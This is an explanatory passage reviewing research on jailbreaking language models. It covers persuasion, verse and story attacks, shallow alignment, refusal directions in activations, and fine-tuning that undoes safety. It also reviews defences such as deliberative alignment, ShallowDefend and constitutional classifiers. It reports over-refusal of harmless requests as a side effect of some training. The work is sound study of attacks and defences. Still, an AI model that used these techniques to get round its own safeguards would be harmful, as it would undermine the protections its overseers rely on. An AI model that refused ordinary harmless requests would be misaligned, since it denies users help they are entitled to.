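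These results are higher than the past tense's 88%, but they came from many more attempts. Zeng and colleagues counted a run through all 40 techniques as one trial and allowed ten trials, so a request could get up to 400 attempts. If all requests were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.6% per attempt would be enough to reach 92%. But in a separate test of GPT-3.5, the best techniques succeeded more than 60% of the time on some subjects. Threats, which DAN 5.0 had made famous, generally did poorly.

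Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2 answered none of the 50 requests across three trials, which allowed up to 120 attempts per request. Repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed, so this is stronger evidence of resistance than one failed attempt per request would be. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of feedback from AI models in training may have helped, but they didn't test this.

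A newer study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), has better controls. It paired each persuasive prompt with another of similar length and tone that lacked the persuasion. In 126,000 conversations, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. In their earlier study of GPT-4o mini, it had raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, though the requests were easier.

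One of the most effective techniques was to get help with a milder request first, which raised compliance from 47% to 83%. Gaumond had used a similar approach on ChatGPT in early 2023. All three models had reasoning turned on, and they sometimes recognised the flattery and complied less as a result.

Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models refused only some requests, so an increase of 16 percentage points probably doesn't apply to requests that a model refuses almost every time. The 2026 tests in which single persuasive rewordings seldom worked on newer Claude models better show how firmly recent models can refuse.

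### Verse and stories

ChatGPT's first users had asked for answers in verse, and Wei and colleagues had used harmless poems as a distraction in 2023. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested poems that contained the harmful request itself. The researchers wrote 20 such poems in English and Italian and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies. On average, the models gave unsafe replies to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none.

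The larger part of the study is more informative because it includes plain versions of the same requests. Bisconti and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard test into verse, which raised the average success rate from 8% to 43%. The increase varied widely between companies. The rate rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models and from 9% to 66% for Google's, but only from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's and from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies to poems than to prose.

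This makes the word "universal" in the paper's title hard to defend. Poetry was a serious weakness in most of the models, but some developers had evidently got refusals to carry over to it, perhaps by training on similar material. The paper also suggests that smaller models may resist better because they don't understand the metaphors. The evidence for this from the hand-written poems is thin, since the three GPT-5 models gave unsafe replies to two, one and none of the 20 poems.

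Some models that refused most harmful requests written as poems complied more often when the requests were hidden in stories. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up that tested stories, reports an average attack success rate of 71.3% across 26 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 again did best, but its rate was 33%, compared with 10% for the hand-written poems. The rates for OpenAI's models, some of which had refused nearly every poem, ranged from 35% to 57%.

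## What refusal training changes inside a model

In December 2022, while users were still posting their first jailbreaks, a commenter in an online discussion guessed that OpenAI's training had blocked some of ChatGPT's abilities in certain situations without removing them. The commenter reasoned that to predict internet text, a network has to learn complicated, general abilities that many parts of it come to rely on. Later training could remove one of these abilities or add a small patch that blocks it in certain situations. A patch is much simpler to learn, so training would probably find it first. Another commenter applied this idea to hotwiring a car, suggesting that OpenAI had patched the usual way of asking about it and that a request for a poem about hotwiring happened not to go through the patch.

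Someone else asked why such patches worked so much worse in ChatGPT than in people, who also learn to keep quiet about things they know. One suggestion was that a model can learn an ability from almost any text, but learns what to withhold only from labelled examples. Another was that people are also bad at keeping secrets, but face far fewer attempts to extract them than ChatGPT did.

The first commenter said there was no way to know if the guess was right, because nobody could see inside neural networks in enough detail. By 2024 researchers could test parts of the guess, but only on models whose developers had published the weights (another word for parameters). The model behind ChatGPT in 2022 was closed, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements on it. All the direct evidence on what refusal training changes therefore comes from open models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, or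 from small models that researchers trained themselves.

### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, a pattern they called shallow alignment. They compared two open chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT, with the base model each was trained from.

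Both chat models worded their refusals very uniformly. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

To see how far into a reply the training reached, the researchers needed harmful answers that both versions of a model could process. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write one for each request. They then gave the chat model and the base model the same request $x$ and the same first part of the answer, $y_{<k}$, and compared their predictions for token number $k$:

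$$D_{\rm KL}\big(\pi_{\rm aligned}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\rm base}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)=\sum_{v}\pi_{\rm aligned}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\rm aligned}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\rm base}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions move further apart. Suppose a reply can only start with "Sorry" or "Sure". If the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 96% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.7.

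For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens than later on. Once the text contained the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the rest in much the same way as the base model, which had no refusal training.

This comparison covers all the fine-tuning that turned a base model into a chat model, so some of the difference at the start may have nothing to do with safety. To test the openings directly, Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with a few words of refusal and let the models write the rest. GPT-4 judged how many of the replies were harmful.

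| Start of the reply | Llama-2 base model | Gemma base model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the Llama-2 chat model gave harmful replies to 0% of the requests and the Gemma chat model to 2.1%. The base models looked about as safe when given a five-word refusal to start their replies, because they had learned in pretraining how text with such an opening usually continues. Training that only made such openings more likely could therefore produce a model that passed ordinary safety tests.

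The researchers also tried the reverse, starting the Llama-2 chat model's reply with part of a harmful answer. Five tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42%, and 40 tokens raised it to 57%. Wei and colleagues had asked models to write an agreeable opening, which a model could decline to do, but these researchers supplied the opening themselves. The rate levelled off well below 100%, so the chat model had some resistance left beyond its opening, though perhaps not much, since the base model produced harmful replies only 68.6% of the time without a supplied opening.

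### What a shallow refusal means for rewording

Some invented numbers show how a model like this can look safe and still be easy to jailbreak. Suppose it opens agreeably on 2% of harmful requests, and in 5% of those replies it reverses and refuses after all. The share of requests it answers is

$$0.02\times(1-0.05)=0.019$$

or 1.9%. Now a user puts the request into a film scene, which raises agreeable openings to 60%. If the model still reverses only 5% of the time, it answers

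$$0.60\times(1-0.05)=0.57$$

or 57% of requests. The new wording has affected only how the reply starts, but hardly anything after the start stops the model from finishing the answer. If it reversed 90% of the time instead, the same film scene would get answers to only 6% of requests.

A shallow refusal would also help explain why some of ChatGPT's first users succeeded by just asking again. A chat model usually picks each token partly at random, so it sometimes leaves out its usual apology. Qi and colleagues tested a stronger version of this on the Llama-2 chat model by drawing many samples under different randomness settings. They got harmful replies to 54.9% of the 330 requests without rewording any of them.

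ChatGPT's behaviour in 2022 was consistent with shallow alignment. It tended to open its refusals with stock phrases, and slightly rewording a request often avoided a refusal. But other explanations would also fit, and measuring how far the model diverged from its base model would require both models' full predictions for each token.

### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write replies for supervised fine-tuning would not naturally give three steps of a hotwiring guide and then refuse to continue. In RLHF, the model writes the replies itself. Once it has learned to start with an apology, it almost never begins by agreeing to a harmful request, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow such an opening.

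*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found another reason why refusal training mostly changes the start of a response. When a model learns to imitate a text, training pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose a base model gives an apology a 5% chance of following a question about hotwiring, and gives "cannot" a 95% chance of following "I apologize, but I". Then $1-p$ is 0.95 for the apology but only 0.05 for "cannot". The push is weaker later in the refusal because the model can already finish a refusal once it has begun one.

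Lyu and colleagues proved that training updates concentrate on the early tokens if the base model is nearly certain about the later ones. They then measured how certain real base models are, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, the average probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off at roughly 50%, for both refusals and harmful answers. That is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next, but it is far below the near-certainty in the proof, so the effect is presumably weaker in real models than in the theorem.

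Their analysis also gives a reason to doubt that a longer protected stretch would be enough. A model tends to continue whatever it has started, and Lyu and colleagues could divert one into a harmful answer even when it was well into a refusal. To do this, they had to edit the reply as the model wrote it, which ChatGPT's users could not do.

Shallow changes are also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with answers. After six updates to its weights, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions had changed most at the first few tokens. Six updates can hardly have taught it much about crime, so it must already have had most of that knowledge, as the commenter's patch theory predicts.

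The researchers then repeated this kind of fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, applied much more strongly to the first five tokens than to the rest. The share of harmful replies rose to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. On Gemma the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is better evidence than the divergence alone that the opening matters, because they changed how training treated the opening and the outcome changed with it.

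### Training a model to recover

If refusals are brittle because models never practise backing out of a harmful answer, developers can train them to do so. Qi and colleagues wrote training examples in which a harmful request is followed by the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Ordinary training data lacks such examples because people don't write that way.

The researchers used 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came straight after the request, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to keep it as helpful as before. Because Meta had not published its training process, they applied this to the finished Llama-2 chat model and could not test what would happen if a developer included such examples from the start.

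| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| An algorithm adds odd-looking text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, with a different set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| The same, with a different set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

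The extra training made Llama-2 only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also affected later parts of the reply, as intended, with divergence from the base model rising at later tokens.

The extra training worked very well on partly written harmful answers, which closely resemble the training examples. It worked less well on the odd-looking text, which still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. None of the tests used the kinds of rewording that worked on ChatGPT, such as role play or verse, so they don't show how much the recovery training would have helped against those. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

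Later work has confirmed that training can reach deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, reports a method that made the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. But *ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026, still describes shallow alignment as a known property of current models, although it cites the measurements from 2024 as its evidence.

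### One direction for refusal

A model's predictions are enough to see how refusal training changes its replies, but researchers have to look inside the network to learn how it produces a refusal. At each layer, the network represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If two groups of prompts produce points in different places, the line from the middle of one group's points to the middle of the other's gives a direction.

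Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They took the average activations for each group and subtracted one from the other:

$$\mathbf r=\frac{1}{|D_{\rm harmful}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\rm harmful}}\mathbf x(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\rm harmless}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\rm harmless}}\mathbf x(t)$$

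Here $\mathbf x(t)$ is the vector of activations that prompt $t$ produces at one layer, at a position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. The researchers calculated $\mathbf r$ for many layers and positions and kept the one that had the most control over refusal.

Researchers studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In every one, a single direction in the model's activations was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. When they kept a model from representing this direction, it stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added the direction to the activations for harmless requests, the model refused those. Gemma, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

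Removing the direction hardly changed other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% instead of 79.9% on a broad test of knowledge, and 90.8% instead of 91.2% on school mathematics. But scores fell consistently on a test of truthfulness, perhaps because it includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

These results fit the idea of a patch well. If refusal training had removed dangerous knowledge or spread caution throughout the network, blocking one direction should not have been enough to bring the answers back. The results also mean that developers who publish a model's weights can't rely on its refusals, since anyone can then alter the weights.

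However, blocking the direction did not work equally well in every model. With the direction blocked, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model answered 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with that prompt, which contained explicit safety guidelines. For the largest Llama-2 model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Alibaba's Qwen models showed no such protection. Written instructions could apparently produce refusals in Llama-2 through something other than this direction.

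Arditi and colleagues also tested how a jailbreak affects the refusal direction, though only in the smallest Qwen model and with one string of odd-looking text. A harmful request normally activated the direction strongly, and still did when the researchers added random text of the same length. When they added the jailbreak text instead, the activation was about as weak as for a harmless request. The parts of the network that contribute most to this activation usually draw on the user's instruction, but with the jailbreak their attention shifted to the added text.

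*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) connects the refusal signal with the first word of the reply. The study compared ordinary Llama and Qwen chat models with versions that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. While the reasoning models processed a harmful request, their refusal signal was partly aligned with that of the ordinary models, but it fell sharply at the first token they wrote. The vast majority of their replies opened with something like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they ended in a refusal.

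When the researchers forced the reply to begin with a single safety-related word, the attack success rate fell from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based model and from 49% to 20% in a Qwen-based one. The first word still had a large effect on the rest of the reply in these models. They are small open models, so these results are weak evidence of how the leading closed models behave in 2026.

### Recognising harm without refusing

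Arditi and colleagues warned that they did not know what the direction they found represents. It separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so it could represent refusal itself or the harmfulness that leads to refusal. This matters for explaining jailbreaks, because a request for a film scene about hotwiring a car might work either because the model no longer represents it as harmful or because the model still does but answers anyway.

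*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found some support for the first explanation. In most of the open models it tested, successful jailbreaks weakened the internal signal for harmfulness by the end of the prompt. But the methods that weakened it most, poems and distracting extra tasks, did not have the highest success rates, so something else must also affect whether a jailbreak works.

In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models can represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the software adds to end the user's turn.

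The informative cases were the model's mistakes, when it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When it accepted a harmful request, its internal representation at the end of the instruction resembled those of other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, the representation resembled those of other accepted requests, most of them harmless. The researchers concluded that the model represents harm at the first point and its decision to refuse at the second.

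A summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that the activations at the end of the prompt might also represent harm, and that the model might have misclassified these particular requests. To rule this out, the researchers took harmless requests and asked the model whether each could cause harm, telling it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", even though it made the model refuse the same requests when they were given by themselves.

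With some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. As far as these signals can show, the model still recognized the request as harmful, which suggests that rewording doesn't always work by hiding the harm. Developers could build a safeguard that reads the harmfulness signal directly.

*HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five families of models, but only in certain layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverged most in the late layers.

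### Several directions and many jailbreaks

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) questioned whether only one direction controls refusal. They searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each controlled refusal, as did mixtures of them.

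Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers combine their inputs in complicated ways. The researchers therefore looked for directions that met a stricter test, in which blocking one must not change how strongly the other appears in any layer, and they found several. In a small Gemma model, blocking more of these directions together weakened refusal further, which suggests that each captures a somewhat different part of the mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that using the same target replies to find all the directions may have limited how distinct the mechanisms were.

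In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) partly reconciled the two views. They found a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

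Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportion. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. So a simple control over refusal can exist even though the network represents refusal in a more complicated way. The control was also crude, since turning it up caused over-refusal.

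Blocking the direction for safety refusals had a more selective effect. The model refused far fewer harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. Arditi and colleagues had looked only at harmful requests, where one direction largely controls whether the model refuses.

Different jailbreaks may work in different ways. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts for testing five open models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed.

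The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two when tested on methods they had seen in training. Guessing would score 50%. They were much less reliable on a method left out of their training, where average accuracy was typically below 70% and probes often did worse than guessing. They did consistently better only on a Mistral model that had no safety fine-tuning.

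Probes trained on a model's activations to recognise successful jailbreaks from 34 methods did not reliably recognise those from a 35th. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt, and that no single linear feature explains them all. The researchers could also change the model's behaviour more effectively when they adjusted its activations using non-linear probes rather than linear ones.

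This is compatible with what Arditi and colleagues found. They studied what a model needs in order to refuse, while Kirch and colleagues studied what in a prompt prevents refusal. A model can rely on one mechanism to refuse, and different prompts can avoid triggering it in different ways. A developer's fix that detects role play from the model's internal activations may therefore do nothing to stop requests encoded in Base64.

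### A patch built in the laboratory

According to the commenter's theory, safety training adds a small change that acts on some inputs and not others. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly. They trained small models on an artificial language so that they knew exactly what the safety training had covered.

Each instruction in this artificial language combines a task with something to perform it on. The researchers compare this with real requests to design a bicycle or a bomb. Neither "design" nor "bomb" alone makes a request unsafe, since someone may only want a history of bombs, so a model has to learn which combinations to refuse. The tasks are rules for replacing symbols with other symbols, and a refusal is a special empty symbol.

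The researchers first trained the models to follow all instructions, then used three different methods to teach them to refuse the unsafe ones. To see what had changed, they compared the weights before and after. If $W$ is a layer's weights before safety training and $\Delta W$ is the change, then an input with activations $\mathbf a$ produces

$$(W+\Delta W)\,\mathbf a=W\mathbf a+\Delta W\,\mathbf a$$

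The change in the weights, $\Delta W$, was small. For safe inputs, $\Delta W\,\mathbf a$ was close to zero, so the layer behaved almost exactly as before. For unsafe inputs, $\Delta W\,\mathbf a$ was much larger and moved the activations in directions that the original weights hardly used. As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate groups inside the model.

Jain and colleagues then built jailbreaks to match the two causes that Wei and colleagues had proposed. For competing objectives, they combined safe and unsafe elements in one instruction. For mismatched generalization, they used task symbols that meant the same as familiar ones but never appeared in the safety training, much like a question translated from English into another language. Against one of the stronger training methods, success rates ranged from 31.5% for instructions that paired a safe task with an unsafe one to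 97.2% for instructions that gave the task a mix of safe and unsafe material.

When a jailbreak succeeded, it produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, and $\Delta W$ had little effect on them. The model therefore processed the instruction almost as if it had never had safety training. The commenter had imagined something very close to this about the hotwiring poem.

The stronger training methods separated safe from unsafe inputs more clearly and made jailbreaks harder to construct. Even the weakest method changed the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough. It improved substantially when the researchers enlarged the change by adding more than one times $\Delta W$ to the original weights, and the model still performed well on safe inputs.

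Jain and colleagues also checked some of these results on Llama-2 and Llama-3, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. Safe and unsafe requests again formed separate groups, more clearly in the chat models' deeper layers. But the small models, which used an artificial language, could learn which instructions were unsafe only from the safety training, so nothing else marked an input as unsafe if that training didn't cover it. A real chat model also learns about crime and its victims during pretraining, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found jailbroken models that still represented a request as harmful.

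## Attempts to make refusals hold under rewording

In 2023 OpenAI blocked well-known jailbreak prompts, but adding a few typos often made them work again. Since late 2024, developers have built defences meant to make the wording of a request matter less. Some change how the model generates its answers, so that the model itself refuses more reliably. Others are separate checks on the conversation that block harmful answers the model has failed to refuse. These checks can make a company's service much safer, but they leave the model itself as easy to jailbreak as before.

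### Reasoning about the rules first

*Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) traced jailbreaks partly to two features of earlier training. Models had to answer immediately, without first reasoning about borderline requests, and they had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples. A model taught the rules themselves is more likely to apply them to kinds of requests that the examples missed, so the method mainly addresses mismatched generalization.

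OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then put the relevant rules into the system prompt, had the model reason about a request and answer it, and deleted the rules from the saved example. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to recall the rules. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the rules scored the replies. No human had to write or label the answers.

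In OpenAI's example, the o1 model received a request in ROT13, a cipher that GPT-4 could not reliably follow in 2023. o1 decoded the request in its reasoning, identified it as a question about hiding payments from the police and an attempt to trick the model, and refused. Wei and colleagues had inferred that plain text already in the conversation helps to trigger a refusal. A model that reasons before replying can write that text in its reasoning, even when the user has forbidden it in the reply.

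o1 combined safety and helpfulness better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro on a test of jailbreaks and a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous. But rewording harmful requests in the past tense still often got past o1-preview, so a model that has learned a rule can still misjudge which requests the rule covers. The reasoning also adds time and computing to every reply.

### Writing down a decision

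*ShallowDefend*, the October 2026 study from the University of California, Davis and Microsoft Research, makes the reasoning shorter and easier to check. It builds on the idea of shallow alignment. If the first few words set the course of a reply, they are the best place for a safety decision. The model first writes a brief assessment of what the user really wants, then a single word, "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply, which has to continue from text that already contains the decision. When the researchers forced the word to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before they had trained the model to use the format.

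The researchers trained the model on conversations of several turns. Half spread harmful requests over the turns using five attack methods, and half were harmless. Because the researchers knew which were which, a simple program could reward the right word without a judge. They rewarded only the last turn, where the attacker asks for what he wants. Gaumond had worked towards the Holocaust story in much the same way.

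| Measure | Llama-3.1 8B before | After | Qwen3 8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five multi-turn tests | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies, jailbreaks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

After training, both models refused too many harmless requests, including more than half of those in XSB. XSB and XSTest consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would be refused far less often. Jailbreaks written by people still worked on the Llama model about four times in ten. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The study covers only two small open models, and the tradeoff might be better in a large one.

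### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Both methods still have the model decide whether to answer a request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argued that this decision is brittle because it depends on the intent suggested by the user's wording. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

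Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores what the model writes. One reward model rates how safe the reply is, $s$, and another rates how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

Suppose someone asks how to hotwire a car. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for an overall score of 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, and might score 0.1 overall. A reply that explains in broad terms how thieves get into cars, and suggests a locksmith, might score 0.6. These scores are invented, but OpenAI's revised rules do allow a broad overview of car thieves' methods. Moving the question into a film scene doesn't change the scores much, because hotwiring instructions look the same wherever they appear.

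Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores leaves a loophole. A reply that breaks the rules slightly, with a safety score of 0.7, but is completely helpful would get 0.7 and score higher than the safe overview. This may be why the method did slightly worse than refusal training on openly malicious requests about crime in the researchers' controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training. Yuan and colleagues thought the extra failures were probably minor.

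The other results favoured the new method. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the intent was unclear and 10 when it was malicious. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the training. In the controlled comparison, safety improved on requests with unclear intent and stayed about the same on malicious ones overall. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

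GPT-5's failures were also milder. On biology questions that could help someone make a weapon, 14.7% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Those prompts were a sample of ChatGPT traffic on sensitive subjects, not a collection of jailbreaks. In later tests of rewording, GPT-5 resisted most of the hand-written poems that got past other models' safety training, but putting English requests into the past tense still made unsafe replies from its successor, GPT-5.1, much more common. Wording evidently still mattered after training that scored the answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a different approach, which adjusts a model's activations so that the model still declines but explains why and offers an alternative.

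### Checking while the model writes

Qi and colleagues' recovery training taught models to back out of a harmful answer, but Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that it only moved the problem further into the reply. When they gave Gemma-2 9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer to continue, the ordinary model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests.

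Their own method needs no retraining of the model. Chat software puts a marker before each reply to show that the assistant's turn has begun, and safety training has taught models to start their refusals right after it. Every 100 tokens or so, the system copies the unfinished conversation, inserts the marker again and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the real reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the reply.

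A second version skips the extra writing and instead applies a probe to the model's activations at the inserted marker. Such a probe could barely distinguish harmful from harmless conversations right after the prompt, but it could do so easily as the reply grew longer. On Gemma-2, the probe stopped nearly all the 500-token cases, while the version that waits for a refusal stopped between 79% and 94%.

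Zhang and colleagues also tested rewording. One automated rewriting method succeeded 94% of the time on the Gemma-2 model with recovery training and 92% on the ordinary one, so the recovery training did not help. Across four attacks, three of them based on rewriting, the probe cut the average success rate from over 50% to 2%. Rewording disguises the request, but if the model starts to write steps for hotwiring a car, those steps are still recognizable. That might not hold for a reply in code, which these attacks did not involve.

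The probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, presumably on top of the 14% that Gemma-2 refused on its own. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, while a separate filter took nearly half a second to process a 10,000-token reply. A few harmful words can reach the user before the system cuts the reply off. The method only works where a company runs the model, since anyone with their own copy can switch the checks off.

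### Filters that see both sides of a conversation

Anthropic put most of its effort into separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one that checks the user's prompts and another that checks the model's reply as it is generated. Both were trained on synthetic examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", here a written list of what is harmful and what is allowed. The researchers altered the examples to add variety and included plenty of harmless text to limit false alarms. This method addresses mismatched generalization directly by supplying the kinds of input that refusal training missed, and the constitution makes it easy to generate more when a new trick appears.

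Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first system required 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic. They also found two ways around it. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or get the model to answer in innocent-sounding terms that only made sense alongside the question. Both worked because each classifier checked only half of the exchange. Such disguises can also make the model less capable. Two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

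The successor reads the reply together with the prompt. To save computing, it works in two stages. A probe on the model's own activations checks every exchange at almost no cost, and passes about 5.5% of traffic on to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\rm final}=0.55\,z_{\rm probe}+0.45\,z_{\rm classifier}$$

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time so that one alarming word would not block a chemistry student's question.

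Researchers paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
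| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is very large, but the gain in security is less certain because serious jailbreaks were so rare. If the last system were as weak as the first, 198,000 independent attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The better evidence is that some 1,700 hours of work produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The paid attackers also found no such jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

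These classifiers cover only weapons of mass destruction. They would not block a question about hotwiring a car, so whether the model refused would depend on its own training.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before and after release by trying to jailbreak them. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that each work across a range of harmful requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its testers had found one in every system they had tried.

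Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak quickly. The institute measured how long an expert needed to get help with biological misuse from two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes with a publicly known trick, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute credits the increase to extra layers of protection, including methods like deliberative alignment and constitutional classifiers. The comparison covers two unnamed models and one subject, chosen to illustrate progress, so the fortyfold increase does not establish a general trend.

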